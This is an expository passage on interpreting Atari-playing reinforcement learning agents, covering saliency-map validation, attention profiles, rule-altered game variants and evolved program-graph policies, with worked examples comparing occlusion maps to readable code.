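The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. The researchers had formed this impression themselves from watching the maps. They checked it first on 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and then by moving salient enemies closer to the player or further away. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency, so a negative number means that nearer enemies were brighter:

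| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The object maps show no consistent pattern even in ordinary play. In the blur maps, all five enemies were somewhat brighter when they were near the player. Someone who concluded that closeness caused the brightness would have been mostly wrong, because when the researchers moved the enemies, only a weak effect remained, and only for the first enemy. Something that usually accompanies closeness, such as the part of the maze where the player and enemy meet, probably produced the rest.

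Tosch and colleagues observed that the enemies in the original Amidar game travel in fixed loops, so an agent could survive without watching them, just by learning which corridors are safe at which times. The distance experiment doesn't test that explanation, because it recorded the maps but not whether the agent dodged an enemy in an unexpected place.

These studies are small, covering one learning algorithm and two games. Atrey and colleagues call their choice of model arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. They also warn that repeated interventions would work badly on agents with memory. They advise using maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them.

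### Turning maps into measurements

Beylier and colleagues give the fullest reply, in a study whose journal version appeared in 2026. They agree that looking at only a few frames makes it easy to read stories into the maps. They therefore reduce each map to one number per object and compare those numbers across many agents, stages of training and types of map. They then check the result against the agents' behavior.

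They call the set of numbers an attention profile. The simple sum of pixel scores, given earlier, is the version they use with gradient and blur maps. Their main version uses relevance propagation in two stages. The first divides the network's output among the 512 units of the last hidden layer and keeps the set $S$ of units that together account for 90% of it. The second traces each of those units back to the pixels separately. The profile value of an object $o$ combines the two:

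$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S} R_k(x)\sum_{p\in P_o} R^{(k)}_p(x)$$

Here $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of unit $k$ to the output for image $x$, and $R^{(k)}_p(x)$ is the share of that unit's relevance that goes to pixel $p$. Suppose two units have relevances of 0.6 and 0.3, and the ball's pixels get half of the first unit's relevance and a tenth of the second's. The ball then scores $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.33$. The 50 test images for each game come from both trained and untrained agents, and every image must show all the listed objects without overlaps.

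The researchers measured how well the profiles of their A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN agents separate by algorithm, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to 1 (complete separation). The scores were 0.80 for Pong, 0.88 for Space Invaders, 0.90 for Breakout and 0.93 for Ms. Pac-Man. The maps therefore differ by algorithm, but we can't tell from these scores what the differences mean.

Recoloring the bricks in Breakout had shown that the DQN and QR-DQN agents relied on them, and Beylier and colleagues looked for the cause. Both agents learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they reuse many times, and the researchers trained new agents with buffers holding from 100 to 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share of the map rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small buffers also coped better with recolored bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN,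 and there were only three agents per setting, but both the map and the behavior changed as predicted when the researchers varied the suspected cause.

Three versions of a custom Pong game tested whether rewards shape the profile. One had a single ball. Another added a second ball that earned nothing. In the third, the agent gained a point for hitting the second ball and lost a point for missing it. The profiles favored the first ball when the second was worthless and the second ball when it was rewarded, with a separation of 0.97 between the two groups. In trials that forced a choice, agents mostly went for the ball with the higher profile score. Swapping the balls' colors in training did not change the pattern.

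The paper attributes the difference to the rewards alone, but its appendix lists another difference between the balls. The worthless ball bounced off the opponent's paddle, while the rewarded ball passed through it. The agents' choices still support using the profiles to tell which ball matters to an agent, but they are less conclusive about why it matters.

The third study used the button-pressing task, in which agents controlled a simulated arm. The agents received camera images and readings from their own joints. Their profiles favored the joint readings, so Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had memorized where the buttons were. The buttons scored about 1.3 standard deviations higher in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones ($p = 0.009$). Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but it was inconclusive. This is the weakest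 of the three studies because the two groups also differed so much in skill. Moving the buttons for an agent trained with fixed ones would test more directly whether it had memorized their positions.

### How much of the criticism this answers

The profiles largely deal with the complaint that maps are subjective. Two people who use the same images and object labels will get the same numbers, and averaging over dozens of agents makes it harder to pick out a striking frame. Experiments can also disprove the claims. If recolored bricks had harmed all four algorithms equally, the brick profiles would have been useless as a warning.

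Some subjectivity remains in the list of objects, because a person decides beforehand what counts as one. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that relations such as distance or speed are hard to label. If an agent responded to the gap between ball and paddle, the method would only give a separate score for each object. Biases in the maps also affect the scores. When the researchers doubled the ball's size, its score went up even in untrained networks, which can't have learned anything about balls.

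Repeating the results with other maps is also a weaker check than it seems. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and blur versions, the researchers tracked changes in the last hidden layer, not the output. Giving the agent's output layer random weights would not change those maps, so they can't show that an object affects the choice of action. The relevance version does start from the output.

These results don't reveal the agent's representation, the middle part of Atrey and colleagues' template. A high brick score and a collapse after recoloring show that a DQN agent depends on the look of the bricks. It might use them to find gaps, or it might only need the familiar colors to pick out the ball in front of them. Recoloring is a distortion in Atrey and colleagues' terms, since the game itself stays the same, and it can't distinguish these two explanations. Removing particular bricks, as Tosch and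 colleagues did, could distinguish them.

### Changing the rules of the game

Researchers can also test the agent on an altered game, without using a map. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters games by overwriting the console's memory while the original program runs. In Freeway, ten bytes hold the colors of the cars, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. Other changes are harder to make. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in two places, and the game immediately undoes any change to one of them. To make the opponent freeze after each return, the software has to overwrite the other one whenever the ball is traveling towards the agent.

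The paper offers 50 variations of 16 games. PPO agents trained on the original games, and people who had practised on them, then played some of the variations without further training. The table also shows PPO agents trained on the variation itself:

| Game and change | PPO, original | PPO, changed | PPO trained on the change | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes after its return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
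| Freeway: all cars black | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: all cars at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

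The human averages are rough, since as few as three people played each game, but they are still a useful comparison because people's scores rose on every change here except the one in Boxing. The third column of scores matters more for interpreting the agents, because it shows that an agent trained against the freezing opponent reaches 18.1. That version of Pong can therefore be played well from pixels, and the original agents' drop to −12.6 reflects what they had learned. The drop fits the earlier finding that such agents follow the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues use this case to argue against saliency maps, because a map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is copying its height.

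A fall in score can also have more than one explanation. In Kangaroo, the agents scored zero without monkeys, but so did agents trained on that version from the start. With no monkeys to punch, the original agents could have earned points only by climbing to the joey. They scored zero because they had never learned to do that, not because they misread the screen. The researchers inferred from the drop in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze that the agents follow a remembered route. The uneaten pellet in the survey is consistent with this, but the unfamiliar walls could also have disrupted the network's visual processing.

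The larger study by Blüml and colleagues, described earlier, found similar failures across more games and agents. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), the newest version of the approach, gives researchers finer control by rewriting more than 45 Atari games so that anyone can edit the rules in the source code. Editing the console's memory can remove Kangaroo's monkeys, but it can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't stored there. In the rewritten game, researchers can do both, and they can also penalize the agent for punching. On altered versions of 15 games, PPO agents again mostly did worse than on the originals and rarely did better.

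An agent can train on 100 million steps of pixel images in under an hour on one graphics card, so a researcher who suspects a shortcut can remove it, retrain and compare the two agents on the same day. But the paper warns that policies don't transfer directly between separately written simulators, because tiny differences between the games disrupt them. To test a story about an existing agent, a researcher still has to alter the game in which that agent learned.

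## How is a policy written as a program graph, and how does a person read it?

Researchers can alter a game and try to infer an agent's rule from its behavior. They can also train the agent as a program from the start, so that a person can read the rule directly. In a program graph, the screen image is the input, named operations pass their results to later ones, and the final results determine the action.

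Researchers usually produce such programs by genetic programming. A computer generates random programs, has them play the game, keeps the best scorers, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. The method uses only the game score and doesn't calculate gradients, so the programs can include operations whose output jumps suddenly, such as "is x greater than y?".

### From a list of numbers to a graph

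Cartesian genetic programming, or CGP, stores a program as a list of numbers, the genome. The name comes from early versions, which placed the operations on a grid and located them by row and column. A made-up genome for a Pong-like game with two actions could look like this:

`0 0 0 | 3 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 2 1 3 | 4 4 2 | 2 3 0 | 4 6`

Node 0 is the screen. Each group of three numbers then gives one node's function and the two nodes that supply its inputs. Functions that need only one input don't use the other. The last two numbers identify the nodes that supply the scores for "up" and "down", and the agent takes the action with the higher score.

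| Node | Genes | Operation | Reaches an output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 | top half of node 0 | yes |
| 2 | 3 0 1 | maximum of node 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 0 0 | bottom half of node 0 | yes |
| 4 | 2 1 3 | mean of node 1 | yes, "up" |
| 5 | 4 4 2 | half the difference between nodes 4 and 2 | no |
| 6 | 2 3 0 | mean of node 3 | yes, "down" |

To find the nodes that affect the outputs, the software starts at the outputs and follows the inputs backwards. Node 4 takes its inputs from node 1 and the screen, and node 6 takes its inputs from node 3 and the screen. The software never reaches nodes 2 and 5, so they are not part of the program, but they stay in the genome as "junk" nodes.

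*Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (Wilson, Luga and colleagues, 2018) was the first work to use CGP to play games. Its programs have 40 nodes and three inputs, the red, green and blue layers of the screen. Every gene is a number between 0 and 1, and each node has four genes, which set its two inputs, its function and a parameter. A program for a game that uses all 18 joystick actions also needs 18 output genes, for a total of 178 numbers.

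The software has to convert an input gene $x_n$ into the number of an actual node. With a factor of $N$ that the printed formula leaves out, the rule for node $n$ of $N$ is

$$\text{index} = \bigl\lfloor x_n\,(n + r(N-n)) \bigr\rfloor$$

With 43 nodes in all, $n = 20$ and the paper's setting of $r = 0.1$, the bracket equals 22.3, so a gene of 0.5 points to node 11. Since the bracket is slightly larger than $n$, a node can sometimes take its input from a later one. It then receives the later node's value from the previous step, which gives the program a simple memory.

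Each node multiplies its result by its parameter, which the software first rescales to between −1 and 1. A node that computes a mean can therefore output minus the mean, and a reader who overlooks the sign will get the rule backwards.

### Mutation and selection

Wilson and colleagues start with one random genome and make nine copies of it. In each copy, about 10% of the node genes and 60% of the output genes get new random values. Each copy plays one game, and if one does at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent. The search stops after 10,000 programs, or about 1,100 rounds.

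Accepting ties lets mutations build up in junk nodes, where they have no effect on play, until a later mutation connects one of those nodes to an output. In the example, changing the last gene from 6 to 5 would bring nodes 5 and 2 into the program and replace the rule for moving down. Wilson and colleagues cite several studies in which junk nodes helped the search.

The choice of functions determines what a person will later have to read. The paper lists 53, and none comes from an image-processing library:

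| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | average of two inputs, half their difference, product, square root, sine |
| Comparison | whether x is less than y, the larger of two inputs |
| Statistics | mean, standard deviation, maximum, skewness |
| Lists and matrices | the part before or after a cut, the value at one position, differences between neighbors, reversal, rotation |
| Constants and wires | a fixed number, a matrix of zeros, an input passed on unchanged |

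A node may receive a whole picture or a single number. Arithmetic functions work on every pixel, while statistical functions reduce a picture to one number. If two pictures differ in size, the software crops them to the smaller size. It also limits every result to between −1 and 1. If the final output is a picture, the software uses its average. No function in the list finds objects, so a program has to work out the position of a ball from cuts, averages and differences.

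### What the evolved programs do

In Kung-Fu Master, the player walks along a corridor while enemies attack from both sides. One evolved program scored 57,800 by alternating between a crouching punch and a sideways movement. Wilson and colleagues worked out this strategy from the graph and the values of its nodes during play. In most cases, the program chooses the punch based only on the average brightness of one color layer. Crouching also avoids half the bullets, and the sideways movement sometimes dodges an attack. One of the researchers tried the crouching punch by hand and scored higher than when playing normally.

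The Centipede program is simpler still. Only one of its outputs is ever active, "down, left and fire", and no pixel influences it. The player goes to the bottom left corner, which is safe from most enemies, and shoots until the game ends. This program comes from early in the search. Later programs use the screen to dodge, but most return to the corner afterwards.

Boxing needs a program that responds to the opponent. The evolved agent advances with a series of jabs and pins the other boxer against the ropes. Wilson and colleagues say that a person can read this program too, but that it is more complex and does more with the image. Their clearest explanations are of simpler programs, such as the one for Kung-Fu Master, and they don't give a similar reading of the Boxing program.

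These are the average scores from five searches per game, next to a professional games tester and the best of five neural agents in the paper's comparison:

| Game | Evolved program | Human tester | Best neural agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung-Fu Master | 57,400 | 22,736 | 40,835 |
| Centipede | 24,708 | 11,963 | 4,881 |
| Boxing | 38.4 | 4.3 | 77.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,568 | 15,693 | 2,251 |
| Breakout | 13.2 | 31.8 | 766.8 |

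The programs had the best score of any artificial agent in 8 of 61 games. According to *Evolutionary Computation*, a set of lecture slides, a neural agent called Agent57 outperformed many of these results two years later.

The scores may also be too high, because each program played only one game before selection. With some luck, a mediocre program can get a high score and then survive for hundreds of rounds. Cofala, Elend and Kramer (2020), in *Tournament Selection Improves Cartesian Genetic Programming for Atari Games*, rebuilt the method, ran it ten times per game and tested each final program in 20 new games. They compared it with a version that retests the parent every round and averages its scores, and with one that also keeps a larger and more varied population:

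| Game | Original: in the search | Original: new games | Retested: in the search | Retested: new games | Larger population: in the search | Larger population: new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 6,555 | 2,172 | 2,799 | 2,560 | 4,456 | 3,312 |
| Boxing | 49.0 | 11.1 | 14.0 | 7.8 | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,469 | 611 | 947 | 856 | 1,255 | 1,157 |
| Space Invaders | 987 | 595 | 645 | 642 | 650 | 650 |

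The original version lost between 40% and 77% of its score in new games. The larger population produced significantly better programs in Asteroids and Ms. Pac-Man, but not in the other two games. An evolved program is worth retesting before anyone tries to explain it, because its success may have been mostly luck.

### Programs that bid

*Emergent Tangled Graph Representations for Atari Game Playing Agents* (Kelly and Heywood, 2017) introduced the tangled program graph, which divides the work among many small programs grouped into teams. Each program has one action and computes one number, its bid, from the screen. On every frame, all programs in the starting team compute their bids, and the program with the highest bid wins. If its action is a joystick position, the agent uses that position. Otherwise the action points to another team, whose programs bid on the same frame.

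Suppose the programs in the starting team bid 4.1 for "fire", 7.3 for "go to team B" and −2 for "left". The highest bid wins, so the agent moves to team B. The bids there are 0.5 for "up" and 0.2 for "go to the starting team", so the agent presses up. If the bid for "go to the starting team" had been higher, the agent would have taken the next highest bid, because a decision can't visit a team twice. Every team has at least one program with a joystick position, so every path ends in an action.

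The bids come from short lists of arithmetic instructions that work on numbered storage places called registers. In an example from Kelly and Heywood, the program subtracts register 3 from register 0, divides the difference by register 7 and takes the logarithm of the result. The bid is the difference, with its sign flipped if the difference is smaller than the logarithm.

If register 0 starts at 10, register 3 holds 4 and register 7 holds 2, the difference is 6 and the logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the bid is 6. If register 3 holds 9.5 and register 7 holds 0.1, the difference is 0.5 and the logarithm of 5 is about 1.61, so the bid is −0.5. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but it doesn't show how to describe the calculation in terms of a ball or an enemy.

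The method's screen encoding makes this harder. It divides the picture into 42 × 32 tiles and describes each tile with a number from 0 to 255, whose eight binary digits record which of eight colors occur there. A tile containing only one color may have the value 1, while a tile containing only another color may have the value 128. The difference between two tiles' values therefore depends on the arbitrary order of the colors and doesn't measure brightness or distance.

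The graphs begin as single teams of two to five programs. In each generation, the software deletes the worst half of the policies and replaces them with altered copies of the survivors. A mutation can redirect a program's action to another team, which is how larger graphs form, but a large graph survives only if it beats simpler ones. The results differ a lot in size:

| Game | Score | Human tester | Teams | Instructions per decision | Share of tiles used |
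|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 577 | 1,188 | 3 | 165 | 7% |
| Battle Zone | 47,233 | 37,800 | 4 | 123 | 11% |
| Centipede | 34,732 | 11,963 | 28 | 516 | 39% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,156 | 15,693 | 111 | 1,036 | 83% |

Across 20 games, the method beat DQN in 15 and the human tester in 7. Kelly and Heywood had chosen the games in which DQN fell short of human level, so the comparison doesn't show that the method is better in general.

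Only the teams on the path affect a given decision, so a person has less to read. In Kelly, Smith and Heywood (2019), *Emergent Policy Discovery for Visual Reinforcement Learning through Tangled Program Graphs*, the graphs take individual pixels at full resolution as input. An average decision by the Amidar agent passes through four of its 65 teams and uses 0.9% of the pixels, but still involves about 680 instructions.

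Kelly and colleagues traced one decision by an agent in VizDoom, a first-person shooting game. The path went through four teams and ended in "attack". Programs in the second team mostly read pixels from the bar that displays ammunition and health, and those in the third read many pixels near the player's gun. The researchers suggest that the agent may have been checking which weapon it held. They know exactly which pixels the programs read, which a saliency map can't show, but they still infer what the agent does with those pixels from their location. Confirming the explanation would require working through the bids or changing the weapon.

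Such graphs are easier to read when their inputs have names. In *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) describe the decision flow of their graph as fully interpretable. Their agent controls a simulated running robot and receives 19 numbers, including the next obstacle's type and position, so the researchers already knew what each input stood for.

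### One action in every frame

Kelly and Heywood also evolved graphs that could play several games, in *Multi-Task Learning in Atari Video Games with Emergent Tangled Program Graphs* (2017). In Centipede, the best policy in the first random population pressed "up, right and fire" in every frame. They call this policy "completely un-interesting", but it scored 12,890, above the human tester's 11,963 and DQN's average of 8,309. (The paper's text gives 8,390 for DQN, apparently with two digits swapped.) The best policy at the end of the search averaged 30,689. It still shot from the far right but had learned to dodge threats.

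Sticky actions, the random repeats that made the Brute fail, don't affect a policy that always takes the same action. Both research groups found their policies with sticky actions turned on.

Ignoring the screen can also help in games other than Centipede. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of controllers for 61 games, in which those given fixed random noise instead of the screen did best in seven games and those given the pixels did best in only five. In the graph of a one-action program, a reader can see immediately that the screen plays no part, because no path leads from it to the action.

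### Limits on size, and three recent scores

Evolved programs tend to accumulate code that adds little to their performance. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, a 2026 paper on evolving game characters, points out that this bloat makes programs harder to read and edit, which weakens one of the main reasons for using them. CGP limits growth by fixing the length of the genome, whereas tangled program graphs rely on competition with simpler policies. In *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024) evolved effective robot controllers with CGP and a related method, and found that the graphs tended to be small enough to read.

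*Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies* (2025) builds readability into the search by limiting the size of the graphs it evolves and using only simple, well-understood operations. On three Atari games, the researchers report competitive policies that they could understand completely. They also compare their readings of the graphs with saliency maps and other standard explanations. The limits probably also rule out some good policies, because the search can't produce a policy that needs more operations than the size limit allows.

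Berghegger, De La Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Interpretable Visual Control Policy Search and Synthesis*, give scores for a method of the same kind. They list them in an entry for an award for results that compete with human performance:

| Game | Average | Best | Human average they cite | Best reinforcement learning score they cite | Wilson and colleagues, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
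| Pong | 19.47 | 21 | 14.6 | 21 | 20 |
| Freeway | 26.09 | 28 | 29.6 | 34 | 28.2 |
| Bowling | 172.2 | 223 | 160.7 | above 200 | 85.8 |

The programs beat the human average in Pong and Bowling but not in Freeway. That average is a loose standard, since the people who played Pong for the HackAtari study averaged −13.7. The comparison with other reinforcement learning agents uses best scores, which are a poor guide to a typical game. The large gain over the 2018 programs is in Bowling, where Kelly and Heywood's graphs had already averaged 223.7 in 2017. However, lucky games may have inflated the older CGP scores, so the new method may have improved more than the table suggests.

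Berghegger and colleagues also studied how the search gets stuck in local optima. A local optimum is a program that every small change makes worse, even though a very different program would be better. Staying in the corner in Centipede is probably one. A mutation that makes the agent leave the corner occasionally, without yet dodging well, will usually lower the score, so the search keeps the parent program. The researchers used search trajectory networks, which are graphs of the paths taken by many searches, and found strong local optima that attracted the searches.

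Another problem they describe is fragility, where a program does well under its training conditions but fails when those conditions change. Their remedy for both problems is to test each program under several representative conditions during the search, so that a trick that works in only one condition earns a low average score. This probably wouldn't eliminate a strategy like the Centipede corner, which doesn't depend on how a particular game unfolds.

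### Separate stages and written code

Separating image processing from the choice of action can make a program easier to follow. Custode and Iacca (2022), in *Interpretable pipelines with evolutionarily optimized modules for reinforcement learning tasks*, evolved two readable modules together. One extracts a few features from the image, and the other uses them to choose an action. A person can check each module separately, for instance by checking whether a feature follows the ball before looking at what the agent does with it. On three Atari games, the results were comparable to those of black-box agents when the game ran without random frame-skipping, but performance fell when frames were skipped at random. The agents may have relied on exact timing, although the drop alone doesn't prove it.

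Language models can write policies directly as computer code. *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MLES, in which a model that can process both text and images writes candidate programs. The software runs these programs and selects among them, as in genetic programming. CGP creates new versions by changing numbers at random, whereas the model in MLES receives visual evidence of how a program behaved, identifies where it failed and writes a revised version. Once the search ends, the finished program runs without the language model.

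The resulting programs did about as well as neural PPO agents on two tasks. *Discovering Interpretable Programmatic Policies* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, identifies them as Lunar Lander and Car Racing. In the usual form of Car Racing, the agent sees the track from above and controls steering, gas and brakes, so the task is closer to driving by camera than Pong is. Two tasks are not much evidence of how well the approach will work on others.

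Code of this kind can use meaningful variable names and comments, which a CGP graph lacks. The record of earlier versions also lets a person see which failure led to which change. But the language model chooses the names, and they can be wrong, so readers still have to check what the code computes. For example, a variable named `distance_to_edge` might count grey pixels, which would agree with the distance on most stretches of track but not on others.

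### Reading a program step by step

To read a graph, a person prunes it, names what each node outputs, traces the outputs to an action and then tests the result on frames. The made-up Pong program from the start shows how this works.

Pruning removes nodes 2 and 5, which reach no output. In a real program, it should also remove inputs that a function ignores, nodes that always give the same value, and outputs that never win. Wilson and colleagues omitted such outputs from their drawing of the Kung-Fu Master program. A reader should check many games before removing an output, since one that wins once in a thousand frames may be the one that avoids a disaster.

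Next, the reader gives each remaining node a name that describes its output. Nodes 1 and 3 are the top and bottom halves of the screen, and nodes 4 and 6 are the average brightness of each half. A function's name doesn't always show what its node does. Wilson and colleagues found that their searches sometimes used a function outside its normal range just to get a constant, so a node marked "arccosine" might have nothing to do with angles. Recording each node's values during play will reveal such cases.

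Tracing the outputs then shows that the policy moves up if the top half is brighter and down if the bottom half is brighter. It would be hasty to summarize this as "follow the ball" just because the ball is bright.

The test on frames shows what is wrong with that summary. Suppose the background is black, all objects are equally bright, the ball covers 8 pixels and each paddle covers 64. The two halves are the same size, so the number of bright pixels is enough to compare them:

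| Frame | In the top half | In the bottom half | Bright pixels, top | Bright pixels, bottom | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ball, opponent's paddle | own paddle | 72 | 64 | up |
| 2 | opponent's paddle | ball, own paddle | 64 | 72 | down |
| 3 | both paddles | ball | 128 | 8 | up |

In frames 1 and 2, the paddles cancel out and the ball determines the action. In frame 3, the paddles outweigh the ball, and the agent moves away from the ball. The rule was correct, but "follow the ball" described it only when the paddles were in different halves. Ordinary play might rarely include frames like frame 3, so a reader may have to construct one.

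A reader can run the same test inside the graph. If they think a node detects the ball, they can replace its output with a constant and see whether the agent stops responding to the ball. Programs with memory need to be tested on short sequences of play instead of single frames, because their actions also depend on values from earlier steps.

How easy a program graph is to read depends on the reader. Berghegger and colleagues write that the behavior of their agent could be fully explained "with expert knowledge". Nadizar (2025), in the seminar *Interpretable Control Policies*, argues that what counts as interpretable is subjective and depends on the user and the task. For example, a programmer may easily follow a graph of 20 operations that someone who plays the game well can't understand.

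A programmer reading the graph still needs a game player's knowledge. The graph for Kung-Fu Master shows when the agent crouches and punches, but not why this works so well. It works because a crouching fighter is harder to hit, a fact about the game that the program does not represent.

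## What do a map and a program each show about the same agent?

RISE and occlusion need only an agent's inputs and outputs, so they work on both evolved programs and neural networks. If the agent is a program, a person can also check the map against the code that chose the action. De La Torre, Nadizar and colleagues made this comparison on Pong, Freeway and Bowling in *Evolution of Inherently Interpretable Visual Control Policies*. They concluded that readable policies "offer a more complete view of the decision process" than the usual explanation methods.

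### Freeway: two maps and 36 lines of code

Wilson, who co-authored the paper, describes the Freeway comparison in detail in *Methods in Exploration and Interpretability for Automating Discovery* (2025). The researchers ran RISE and occlusion on the evolved programs rather than on neural agents, so a disagreement between a map and a graph can't come from two agents having learned different policies.

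The chicken in Freeway can move up, move down or stay still. The program receives four frames, computes a score for each action and takes the highest-scoring one. Most of its functions come from image processing, such as edge-detecting filters and dilation, which spreads bright areas outwards.

| Score | Frames used | How the program computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1, 2 and 3 | finds the strongest edge in frame 2, usually a car in a middle lane, and tests its position against the center of the screen and the chicken |
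| Up | 3 and 4 | finds the row of the strongest edge near the top of the screen and halves the row number |
| Down | 2 | finds the horizontal position of an edge after several filters, usually a very low value |

Both maps highlighted a car at the top of the screen. Wilson could tell from them that this car influenced the policy, but not how, and it was unclear whether the fainter marks on other objects meant anything. The code showed that the agent moves up when the top car is far from the left corner and uses the middle-lane car to decide when to pause. The middle-lane car hardly stood out from the other traffic on the maps.

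The way the researchers made the maps explains at least part of this apparent failure. According to the caption, they altered only the third or the fourth frame. The program takes the middle car's position from the second frame, so hiding the car in a later frame can't change the position the program uses. A correct map of those later frames should leave the middle car nearly dark. Huber and colleagues covered the same place in all four frames at once, and with that method the car might have shown up.

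Even then, the middle car would show up on the map only at certain moments. Suppose the test behind "stay" gives 1 for yes and 0 for no, as the function's name suggests. If the strongest edge near the top is in row 6, "up" scores 3 and is chosen whatever the middle car is doing. If the edge is in row 1, "up" scores only 0.5, and the test decides between staying and moving. The code covers both situations, but a correct map of the first would leave the middle car dark, so nobody could learn from it that the car matters in the second.

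### Is the program the more complete explanation?

In one sense, the program must be at least as informative as the maps, because the researchers calculated the maps from its outputs. But there is little evidence on whether a person learns more from the program. Wilson calls the work on the three games preliminary. The programs are small by design, and the people who read them had also chosen the functions and run the evolution. A fairer test would give the code to one group of outsiders and the maps to another, then ask both to predict the agent's next action. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that human studies of this kind are costly.

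The maps were also a weak baseline. A researcher without the code could have moved the middle car in the game and watched whether the chicken paused. This test might have revealed the car's role, but the published comparison doesn't include it.

The paper's abstract goes further, calling the result "full comprehension". Wilson cites two standards that help to judge this claim. A policy is simulatable if a person could work through a decision in a reasonable time, and decomposable if it breaks down into parts a person can understand. Wilson considers the second particularly important. The Freeway program is fairly decomposable, but it isn't simulatable, because nobody could dilate a whole frame twice and filter the edges in their head. *Quand les algorithmes évoluent pour explorer le vivant*, a set of slides by co-author Cussat-Blanc, describes interpretability as a continuum, which suits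 this program better than "full" does.

The code also contains an influence that Wilson's summary leaves out. Before the program looks for edges near the top, it dilates the third frame, and the row of the brightest pixel in the fourth frame sets how far the bright areas spread. Comments elsewhere in the code identify the brightest pixel as the chicken. If that is true here too, the "up" score depends partly on how high the chicken has climbed, through a step that looks like routine image processing. The published reading is good, but it includes only what people judged worth mentioning.

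The claim that the program gave a more complete view than these two maps is justified for Freeway. It is harder to justify for large programs, such as a tangled program graph that runs a thousand instructions per decision, or for readers who know nothing about image filters.

### A rule that compares two objects

Choosing the right frame would not have solved every problem, as a made-up Pong policy shows. The policy finds the ball's row, $b$, and its own paddle's row, $p$, counting from the top of the screen. It moves the paddle up if $b$ is less than $p$ and down otherwise. If it can't find an object, it reads that object's row as 0.

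When the ball is in row 20 and the paddle is in row 50, the policy moves the paddle up. Hiding the ball changes its row to 0, so the policy compares 0 with 50 and still moves up. If the paddle is hidden instead, the policy compares 20 with 0 and moves down. A map that records changes of action would therefore highlight the paddle but not the ball.

If the ball is at row 70 instead, the policy moves down. Hiding the paddle doesn't change the action, because 70 is not less than 0, but hiding the ball changes it to up. This map would highlight only the ball.

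The policy compares the same two numbers in every frame. However, someone who had only the first map could reasonably conclude that the agent watches only its own paddle. The second map alone would suggest that it watches only the ball. Someone with both maps might wrongly infer that the agent switches its attention to the ball once the ball drops below the paddle.

A graded output helps a little. Let the score for "up" be $p - b$, so that the agent moves up when the score is positive, and let $c$ be the row that the policy reads for a missing object. Hiding each object then changes the score by

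$$\Delta_{\text{ball}} = (p-c)-(p-b) = b-c, \qquad \Delta_{\text{paddle}} = (c-b)-(p-b) = c-p$$

Both objects now appear on the map, but each one's brightness measures its distance from row $c$. With $c = 0$, the paddle is two and a half times as bright as the ball in the first frame, and the ball is brighter in the second, although the rule always gives them equal weight.

The value of $c$ depends on what the experimenter paints over the object and how the program searches for it. The table shows the results of the test for three values of $c$ on a screen with rows 0 to 83. Each cell gives the change in the score and whether the action flips.

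| A missing object reads as | Ball 20, paddle 50: hide ball | Hide paddle | Ball 70, paddle 50: hide ball | Hide paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| row 0 | +20, same action | −50, flips | +70, flips | −50, same action |
| row 42 | −22, same action | −8, same action | +28, flips | −8, same action |
| row 83 | −63, flips | +33, same action | −13, same action | +33, flips |

Changing the row from 0 to 83 reverses every conclusion about the action. With row 42, neither object affects the action in the first frame, so a map of action changes would be completely dark even though the policy depends on both objects.

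A bright patch can produce a misleading occlusion map. Suppose the program takes the brightest spot on the screen to be the ball, and the patch is brighter than the ball. Covering the ball leaves a bright spot in almost the same place, so the action stays the same, but covering empty space below the paddle makes the program locate the ball there, and the action flips. The map would be dark on the ball and bright on empty space, similar to the false spots that Dai and colleagues found.

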